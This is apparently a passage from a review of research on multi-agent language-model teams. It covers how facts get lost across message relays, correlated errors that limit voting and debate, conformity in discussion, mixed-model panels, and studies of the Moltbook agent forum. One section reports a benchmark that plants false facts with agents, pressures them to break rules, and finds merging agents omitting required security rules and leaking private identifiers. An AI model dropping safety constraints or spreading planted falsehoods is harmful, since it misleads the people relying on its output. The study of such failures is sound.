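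In the lookup task, asking first helps because the agent with the table doesn't know which entry to send. A more compact notation can make the question unnecessary by letting that agent send the whole table. The 16-entry and 64-entry tables fit into 64 tokens when written in hexadecimal, and the model answered all 50 test cases correctly. Asking first reduced the tokens delivered from 61 to 28, but the model calls used about 12,200 tokens instead of 4,700, an increase that message counts don't include.

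The study's main control is a full-information reader, which is the same model given all of the private evidence. If it succeeds where the team fails, the messages probably lacked something. When agents discussed whether a product fitted an order, the two Qwen models made a total of 17 errors. In every case, the messages lacked a relevant fact, and the same model answered correctly when given all the facts. The protocol contributed to these errors because it advised the first speaker to send at most two facts when three were relevant.

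The 1,024-entry table shows the opposite problem. The reader received the complete table but still got three of 25 answers wrong until it had more room to reason. Three errors are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a complete message can be hard to use.

Missing evidence didn't reliably make the readers less confident. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes failed to send the question, and in 17 of the 18 resulting errors, the reader gave its wrong answer a probability of 100%. Gemma-4-E4B left out the question in 32 of 50 cases and answered slightly fewer cases correctly when it asked first (35) than when it sent entries blindly (37). Gemma was right in all 16 cases where both the question and the entry arrived.

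### When agents don't know what the others lack

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests agents that, unlike Chu and Shen's, don't know how the evidence is divided. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which the facts that everyone knows point to a wrong answer. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. One knows that the river has almost reached the bridge, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The leaders must combine these facts to rule out both the bridge and the tunnel.

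Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best group, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Automatically adding each agent's facts to its first message raised accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that agents left facts out of their messages.

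Telling agents to share everything helped less than giving them a short procedure. GPT-4.1 groups told to share everything reached 46.7% on three tasks, while GPT-4.1 groups using the procedure reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent in the procedure shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted.

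The standard prompt may have made the problem worse, because it told agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences. Stronger models can also do well when the setting encourages full disclosure. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2026) reports that pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude 4.0 reliably solved puzzles by sharing all their information. Premature agreement in HiddenBench may also involve conformity to peers, which can make an agent ignore evidence it already has.

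### Constraints that disappear when messages merge

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happens to instructions and facts inside teams of two to six agents. The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, software operations and data engineering. It measures how often agents break a rule under pressure from peers, rely on a false fact planted with one agent, or leak private identifiers into a later task. It also measures how far a tracer, an exact string such as the name of a required security check, travels through the network.

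Across the four models, agents broke the rule in 0.9% to 10.1% of turns and relied on the false fact in 17.7% to 40.3% of responses. Between 2.6% and 4.9% of private identifiers leaked. The tracer travelled 63% to 94% of the way on average, with large differences between topologies. The table compares chains with merging networks, in which several agents feed into one. A drop means that an agent received the tracer in a message and left it out of its own output.

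| Model | Distance travelled, chain | Distance travelled, merging | Drops per link, chain | Drops per link, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 64.4% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 49.4% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 40% | 65% |

In 90 cases, the tracer did not make it through a merging network. In 47 of them, it reached the merging agent, which left it out when combining messages. One such agent wrote a complete deployment plan but omitted the rule that all software images must come from an approved registry, even though one of its two inputs marked that rule as critical. In 22 cases, the tracer never reached the merging agent, almost always because the first agent hadn't mentioned it in any message. In the other 21, an agent after the merging agent dropped it.

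In all-to-all teams the tracer always got through, which Mazumder and colleagues attribute to direct delivery rather than better reasoning. They argue that a better model is no substitute for a better topology, but their results show that both matter, since Qwen kept more in merging networks than Llama did in chains. Each topology also had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. False facts spread least in merging networks with all four models, although the effect of topology was statistically significant only for Llama. An agent that drops details when it combines messages can drop a planted falsehood as easily as a safety rule.

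### Number of agents or length of the chain?

The relay formula depends on the number of relays, not the number of agents. In a population of a thousand, two agents can be anywhere from one to 999 messages apart, depending on the topology. With ε = 0.05, a yes/no fact would arrive as follows.

| Arrangement of 1,000 agents | Relays | Chance that the fact is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 1 | 95% |
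| Star, from one worker to another | 2 | 90.5% |
| Tree in groups of ten, from a worker to the top | 3 | 86.5% |
| Sparse, four neighbours each | 5 or more | 80% or less |
| Chain, from end to end | 999 | 50% |

The experiments by Zeng and by Ghafouri and Ferrara are about the length of the chain, so adding a thousand agents elsewhere in the system wouldn't change their results unless it lengthened the path. Chu and Shen's results depend on what the messages contain and how the reader uses them, and their teams have only two or three evidence holders. In AgentCollabBench, path length and the number of incoming messages correlated only weakly with tracer survival (−0.18 and −0.07), but its teams had at most six agents, too few to show much about long chains.

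When the answer needs a fact from every agent, adding agents makes it more likely that at least one fact is lost. If each fact arrives with probability 0.97, all of them arrive 89% of the time with four agents, 22% with 50 and 5% with 100, even if every agent reports directly to the one that decides. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found in *Silo-Bench* that teams of more than 50 agents never solved the hardest tasks, even though they communicated actively. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues report a similarly sharp drop when each agent holds one segment of a list that the group must sort. Their agents also struggled to agree on conventions and on when to stop, so lost messages were only part of the problem.

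HiddenBench's evidence on group size is weaker. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one with seven, and Li, Naito and Shirado conclude from this that failures worsen as groups grow. But the gain was larger with six agents (20 points) than with five (6 points). Each group size also had different tasks, and every size except four agents had only five to seven tasks. The larger groups had more separate facts to combine.

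## How many independent answers does a large team give?

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions even if they exchange no messages, and different models often do too. The effective number of agents, N_eff, accounts for these shared failures. It is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as little as the real team's average.

### From correlation to an effective number

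Suppose N agents answer a question, and Xᵢ is 1 if agent i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every Xᵢ has the same variance σ², and every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, so the covariance of any two is ρσ². The variance of the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(X̄) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The average of N_eff independent agents would have a variance of σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

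N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction, which Leslie Kish described in 1965, for samples whose members resemble one another. N_eff equals the number of agents when ρ = 0 and falls to 1 when ρ = 1. For values in between, it approaches 1/ρ as the team grows but never exceeds it.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
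| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 100 | 10 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.1, growing a team from 100 agents to 1,000 adds less than one effective agent. A team reaches half its ceiling with 1/ρ − 1 agents, or nine at ρ = 0.1.

### A vote with a small shared error

Suppose eleven agents vote on a yes/no question and each is wrong 5% of the time. The vote fails if at least six are wrong. With independent errors, the probability is

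Σ C(11, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹¹⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 11, or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁶

which is about six failures in a million votes. To add shared errors, Liu and colleagues use a simple model in their paper on budgeted synergy. With probability ρ all agents share one outcome, and otherwise they answer independently. If they share an outcome in 1% of cases, the vote fails with probability

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴

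That is five failures in 10,000, almost 90 times as many. More agents would hardly help, because the first term doesn't depend on their number.

N_eff barely reflects this. With eleven agents and ρ = 0.01 it is 10.0, as if the team had lost one member, yet even nine independent agents would fail only about three times in 100,000. The formula matches the variance of an average, whereas a vote fails only in the rare event that most agents are wrong together. Two teams with the same average correlation can therefore have very different failure rates.

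### Two meanings of "independent"

Suppose a model answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly. If each sample has an independent 70% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over 31 samples would be right about 99% of the time. If the model instead always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, all 31 samples would agree on every question, and the vote would stay at 70%.

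In both cases the samples are independent given the question. Somebody who already knows the model's chances on that question learns nothing about the second sample from the first. But in the second case the samples are completely dependent across questions, because one wrong answer reveals that the other 30 are wrong too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express this second kind of dependence as

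ρ = Var(pₖ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where pₖ is the model's chance of being right on question k and p̄ is its average over all questions. This gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Confusing the correlation between samples on a fixed question with their correlation across a set of questions leads to contradictory counts. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* asserts that independent samples have ρ = 0 by construction, so 30 samples count as 30. That figure applies to a fixed question. When the paper's agents answered a set of hard multiple-choice questions without communicating, the fitted correlation across the set was 0.93, which makes 30 samples worth about 1.1.

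The same two researchers measured both kinds of dependence with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

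error = μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is the extra error shared by all its answers to question j, and u is the remaining error in each individual answer. Averaging more answers shrinks only u. If the true answer is 1,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 100,000, a larger team's average tends to be closer to 100,000.

Teammates' errors were nearly uncorrelated once the error they shared on each question was removed, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Across questions, however, the shared error made up a median of 90.6% of the error variance. With ρ = 0.906, 30 agents give the equivalent of 1.10 independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7% and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers had centred on the truth for every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

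All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at roughly one to two million. This pattern explains only about 17% of the shared part, so most of the shared part is specific to the question. The value of ρ also depends on the questions. It was 0.763 on a small set about counting objects in containers, where using a team of 30 reduced one model's error by 21.7%.

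A low ρ doesn't always mean that the agents contribute more information, because random noise also lowers it. For four of the models, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.4 to 1.0. The spread of the agents' estimates grew more than fourfold, but team error changed by at most about 1%.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

Using several different models instead of copies of one doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from at least 11 developers' product lines 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

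A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843. The vote beat 11 of the models and was almost ten points above the models' average of 0.746, but it scored lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help therefore holds only in comparison with the strongest models.

Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group has the knowledge to answer them even though voting can't recover it. That inference is weak, because if fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

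Faults in the questions caused some of the shared failures. Among the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models didn't have, one depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A correlation between models' errors doesn't show whether the models share a misconception or the test is faulty.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from different companies the same search results and asked them to decide how 1,189 bets on real events had turned out. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*. He had, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. In another case, the sources implied that a bill would cut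 more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme. All three models recognised this but still answered no, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 82.4%. Three models of this accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 91%. The vote was still more accurate when all three models agreed (88.3%) than when one dissented (57.8%), but if the errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right about 99% of the time.

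The same pattern appears in panels of models that grade text or label data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. The table gives the average correlation between errors and the resulting N_eff. The figures for Kota follow from the three correlations between pairs of models.

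| Study | Judges or models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Treating such votes as independent can make an uncertain result look solid. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of texts. Counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

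In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. In two other tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed all its judges despite its low N_eff. A panel is also useful when nobody knows which member is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers.

Reducing the correlation is only half of the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both do so is

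p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 4% with independent errors and 9.8% with an error correlation of ρ = 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this chance to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original ρ reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a drop in correlation of exactly this size when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. In their measurements, joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, not their written answers.

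### What thirty agents do when they talk

Discussion could correct errors that separate agents share, or make the agents more alike through conformity. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested which happens in teams of up to 30 agents. Its title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, found that each person contributed less as the group grew.

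The main experiments used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The researchers repeated them with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Smaller tests used the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B in a mode that reasons at length, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and mixed teams. The tasks were 724 hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond), and 1,017 mathematical word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard).

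Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer in two further rounds. What it read before revising depended on the condition:

- In debate, it read the other agents' answers and short explanations.
- In self-correction, it read its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate.
- In the noise placebo, it read answers of similar length to unrelated questions.

The two controls separate the effect of reading what peers think about the question from the effect of simply having another try.

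The study's main measure of N_eff is based on the variety of answers, not on the variance of an average. If a fraction p_v of the agents gives answer v, then

N_eff = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v

Thirty agents that all agree have an N_eff of 1. An even split between two answers gives 2, and thirty different answers give 30. The researchers convert this number back into a correlation with Kish's formula and describe how the correlation changes with team size:

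ρ_N = cN^(−β)

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size, and N_eff levels off at 1/c as the team grows. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but in large teams it is only about N^β/c. With β = 0.25, doubling a large team raises N_eff by about 19%. If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to team size.

The fitted values of c and β for Qwen2.5-7B imply the following N_eff for teams of 30.

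| Condition | MMLU-Hard | GPQA Diamond | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, no revision | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Debate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Self-correction | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Noise placebo | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

On the word problems, debate clearly made the agents more alike. Without peers, β was about 0.25 and N_eff kept growing with team size, reaching about 6, whereas with peers β was close to 0 and N_eff levelled off near 1.8.

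On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Hard, thirty agents gave no more variety than one, whether they debated or never communicated. The paper stresses the result for debating agents, but debate had no extra variety to remove. With four options, 2ᴴ also can't exceed 4, so even a thousand agents guessing at random would appear to hit a hard ceiling.

When fitted to teams of two, three and five Qwen2.5-7B agents, the formula predicted the results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. For the other two small models, the average errors were 5.8% and 11.9%. In these settings, a developer could therefore use a small pilot to predict a large team's results before paying for one, although the study did not test the formula beyond 30 agents.

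### Peers times rounds

The paper also offers an explanation of how agreement spreads. Suppose an agent disagrees with the most common answer, and each peer that holds this answer wins it over with probability α. After reading k such peers in each of τ rounds, the agent still holds out with probability (1 − α)^(kτ). If most agents already agree, the correlation after discussion is approximately

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

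where ρ₀ is the correlation before it. Only the product of peers and rounds matters. With α = 0.05 and a product of 12, a dissenting agent holds out 54% of the time, whether it reads four peers in each of three rounds or two in each of six. Limiting each agent to a few peers thus preserves variety only if the discussion is also short.

The evidence for this is mixed. On the word problems with ten agents, those two arrangements led to nearly the same agreement (0.659 to 0.690), and agreement rose with the product. On MMLU-Hard, agreement ranged from 0.857 to 0.974 among arrangements with a product of four, and it didn't rise with the product, perhaps because it started so high. The value of α also isn't constant. On the word problems, the estimated chance that a wrong agent adopts a peer's correct answer fell from 6.2% per peer in teams of five to 1.4% in teams of 30.

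### Was the lost variety worth having?

The entropy measure gives a team an N_eff of 1 whether its members all find the right answer or all make the same mistake, so it lowers a team's score for agreeing on correct answers. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode answered 87.2% of MMLU-Hard correctly on its own, and five copies had an N_eff of 1.02 after debate. The paper describes this as the tightest ceiling, but much of it may be agreement on correct answers.

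Much of the variety on the word problems consisted of different wrong numbers. When the researchers measured how strongly the agents' successes and failures were correlated, every condition reached a hard ceiling, with or without peers. Debate removed most of the variety but left the team's answers about as accurate as self-correction did. Accuracy on the word problems started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 points with self-correction and by 16.4 with debate. On all three tasks, the difference between the two was statistically within five points.

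Much of the gain from revision probably comes from the prompt, which told agents to answer before giving their reasoning. In the second round, an agent could read its earlier reasoning before answering again. Fortuna and Bertalanič offer the same explanation in their task-type study, which used this kind of prompt with 13 open-weight models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points when each agent had one peer and by 26.6 points when it had 29.

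In the Fermi study, debate made agents' estimates converge without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of estimates within teams of five had shrunk by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave the same number on half or more of the questions. The error shared by all of a model's answers was practically unchanged. Five-agent debate reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single agent, but took fifteen times as much computation as generating one answer. Agents that revised alone improved at least as much, and their estimates spread out instead of converging. A faulty parser had shown agents some wrong peer estimates in 22.5% of the teams, but excluding those teams didn't change the result.

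An observer who looked only at the final round would see five confident agents agreeing almost perfectly, and would miss their disagreement before the debate, which was at least a small sign of uncertainty.

In Kota's study, accuracy was 76.1% with debate and 82.9% with a simple vote, but something other than discussion made the debating agents less accurate before they read one another's answers. Kota attributes the drop to confident agents talking others out of correct answers. However, only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The final answers were right about 76% of the time on average, so the first answers must have been too, although the same models reached 82% in the separate runs without debate.

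Most of the evidence on discussion comes from models with three to eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. In the Ringelmann study, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers varied even less than the small one's. But a more capable model's answers can vary less because more of them are correct, so these results don't establish whether discussion among strong agents suppresses correct minority views.

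### What mixing models adds

Teams of different models give more varied answers than teams of copies. When *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, the ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. β stayed near 0, so mixing models raised the ceiling but did not remove it, although the abstract describes the result as an escape from the hard ceiling.

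The correlation between families determines how far mixing can go. If a large team contains G equally large families, with correlation ρ_W within a family and ρ_B between families, its overall correlation approaches

ρ = ρ_W/G + ρ_B(1 − 1/G)

In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. By this formula, any number of judges from one family is worth at most 1.9 independent judges. Three families raise the limit to 2.5, and an unlimited number of families would raise it only to 2.9.

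Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, they report that across seven benchmarks, two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. They argue that agents can't supply more information about the answer than is missing from the question, and that how close a team gets to this limit depends on its number of "effective channels", K, meaning sources that don't repeat one another. If each channel uncovers a share α of what is still missing, at most a fraction (1 − α)ᴷ of the missing information remains unknown. With α = 0.3, two separate channels leave at most 49% unknown, while 16 agents that amount to a single channel can leave 70%.

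The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one experiment, the agents came from the same three models throughout and only their personas, the roles described in their prompts, differed. With eight agents on GSM8K, varying the personas raised accuracy from 90.5% to 93.7% when the agents voted and from 75.4% to 85.7% when they debated. All the published scores fit a test set of 126 questions, so these gains amount to four and 13 questions. Debate with varied personas was still less accurate than a vote among agents with identical personas.

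Much of the apparent conflict between findings on mixed teams comes from the choice of baseline. Yang and colleagues compare a mixture of the three models with the average of the single-model runs. Mixtures usually beat that average, as the vote on Colombian law did, but beating the best member is harder. In the task-type study, the strongest pool of five models scored 83.2% on mathematics, science and general knowledge, 22 points above its average member and 3.6 points below its best.

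Fermi questions suit mixing better, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In the same study, five models with seven or eight billion parameters together had a typical error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. In the separate Fermi study, however, none of 4,928 possible mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. Mixing seems to help when the models are about equally good and err in different directions, but when one is clearly better, adding the others mostly makes the team less accurate.

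### When one right answer is enough

Voting discards correct answers that only a few agents find. If thirty agents each have an independent 5% chance of success, at least one finds the right answer 79% of the time. A vote would almost certainly reject that answer if most agents agreed on a wrong one. One success is enough when answers can be checked reliably, as with the timing fault in the code review, which a reviewer can demonstrate with a test.

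The task-type study compares these two uses of a larger team. The table shows averages over its 13 models, with first answers only.

| Benchmark | One agent right | At least one of 30 right | Change in vote accuracy, 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
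| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

The chance that at least one agent is right grew by 5 to 20 points, while the accuracy of voting barely improved. The middle column is less meaningful for the multiple-choice tests, because it counts lucky guesses, which can't be checked in an exam. Even with a perfect checker, more attempts help only on questions that the model has some chance of answering correctly.

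Voting also works better for models that reason before they answer. Two models in the study reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and their answers were less correlated than those of the other 11 (0.66 compared with 0.81). Voting among 30 agents raised the two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points over a single agent, while the change for the others was between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Since many current models reason first, the others' flat voting curves may understate what repeated attempts can achieve today.

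Where no simple test exists, an aggregator can compare the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges the agents' steps into a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. A separate auditing model examines the evidence at each branching point and chooses which branch to follow. With models of three to eight billion parameters, this method was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average. It recovered the correct answer to 65% of the school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The researchers trained the auditing model on examples with known answers, so some of the advantage comes from information that a plain vote doesn't have.

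## Do agents in open networks and working deployments repeat one another?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents, the task and usually the topology. On an open network, thousands of people set up agents independently, and researchers mostly observe what the agents post. The largest public record of such posts comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Much as on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment, reply to comments and vote. Many run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer.

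Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February (Li, Ma and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026), but most never wrote anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. On 10 March, Meta announced that it had agreed to buy the platform (Bloomberg Government, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026).

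### The first three and a half days

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyzes 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 agents from the forum's first 3.5 days. Of these messages, 34.1% were exact duplicates. The most common one, with 2,623 copies, began "we are drowning in text", and the second most common advertised a cryptocurrency. Such duplicates increase the number of messages but not the effective number of agents.

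Holtz attributes the duplication to a few viral templates and reports that seven of these make up 16.1% of all messages. But the counts listed for the seven add up to 9,639, or 7.5% of messages. By either figure, most of the duplicates are copies of texts other than these seven.

Holtz also concludes that agents copied messages word for word but produced few near-copies, because only 0.20% of sampled pairs of distinct messages shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. This percentage is misleading because, with roughly 85,000 distinct messages, it means that each has about 170 near-copies on average. Near-copies therefore aren't rare, though they may come from a few spam campaigns, since a single family of about 3,800 similar messages could account for all of them. Word overlap also misses agents that express the same idea in different words.

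Agents responded quickly but seldom held conversations. 94.6% of posts received a comment, and the first arrived after a median of 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. The mean comment depth was 1.07, where 1 is a comment on the post itself and 2 is a reply to that comment. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in only about 20% of cases (reciprocity 0.197). Holtz cites rates of 30% to 70% for some human social networks.

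### How filtering changes the picture

Later studies cover longer periods and treat repeated posts differently. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) removed posts that appeared unchanged more than 1,000 times. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) kept repeated posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reported results with and without one very common type of post.

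| Study | Data up to | Posts | Treatment of repeated posts | Posts with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 13,875 | Kept | 94.6% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | 290,251 | Removed above 1,000 copies | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | Kept | 40.4% |
| Ayan, all posts | 29 March | 2,194,643 | Kept | 28.0% |
| Ayan, conversation only | 29 March | 815,779 | Token commands removed | 61.3% |

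The posts that Ayan separates out are mostly commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens. Outside developers set up a scheme that lets agents claim tokens by posting a short command on Moltbook. Together with a few related types, these commands make up 62.8% of Ayan's posts, and only 8.2% of them received a comment. The overall figure of 28.0% is therefore not a good description of either the commands or the conversation. The commands are highly redundant as text, although each one can earn tokens for the account that posts it.

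Ayan's suggestion that minting also explains much of the shallow conversation in Holtz's data is unlikely to be right, because those data end before the minting surge of February. If token commands attracted comments as rarely in January as they did later, they made up at most 6% of Holtz's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Token commands account for less than a fifth of the commented posts in Ayan's data, so removing them could not change that result much.

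Filtering only posts leaves copied comments in place. In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 79.4% of posts were original, but 51.2% of comments were exact copies of templates, and one comment appeared 10,637 times.

Li, Li and Zhou found that posts were diverse and didn't become more alike over time. Their filter had already removed the most heavily copied posts, so this finding doesn't cover everything an agent might read on the forum. Their test of influence is more informative. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post, and the 20 it wrote afterwards, with the post it commented on. On average, the later posts were no closer to it in meaning than the earlier ones, so conformity doesn't seem to explain the repetition. However, the test requires agents with many posts, and some of the most prolific accounts may be scripts that can't respond to anything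 they read.

Estimates of reciprocity depend heavily on the definition. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3%, and *Agents in the Wild* reports 4.1%. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found about 1%, but their data included only comments made directly on posts. An author who replies to commenters under the original post therefore counts as reciprocating in Holtz's data but not in *Let There Be Claws*.

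The studies also disagree about whether comments respond to the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues call comments "generic outputs" because they share so little vocabulary with the posts. Their paper gives the overlap as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another, and the measure is low whenever a short comment answers a long post. Ayan compared meanings instead of words and found that comments were closer to their own posts than chance would predict. Zerhoudi and colleagues also ran a classifier that found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases, but it was trained on human debates and may misjudge agents' text.

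### Shared instructions, scripts and people

Agents on Moltbook can behave alike without reading one another's messages, because they read the same instructions. An OpenClaw agent that joins the forum regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. For most of the period studied, it did this every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived snapshots of the platform's instruction files, in which every example of how to post used the community "general". That community received 63.4% of all posts.

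The checklist may also explain some of the lack of conversation. Until about 1 March, it had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. A new version made answering these replies the top priority, but authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. The data cover only four days of the new version, too few to rule out a slower effect.

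Comparisons before and after a rule change can mislead when other things change at the same time. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in "general", the daily number of such posts fell by 83%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues present as evidence that hard rules work. But cryptocurrency's share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting in the community must have fallen by about 80%. Most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts therefore probably had causes other than the ban.

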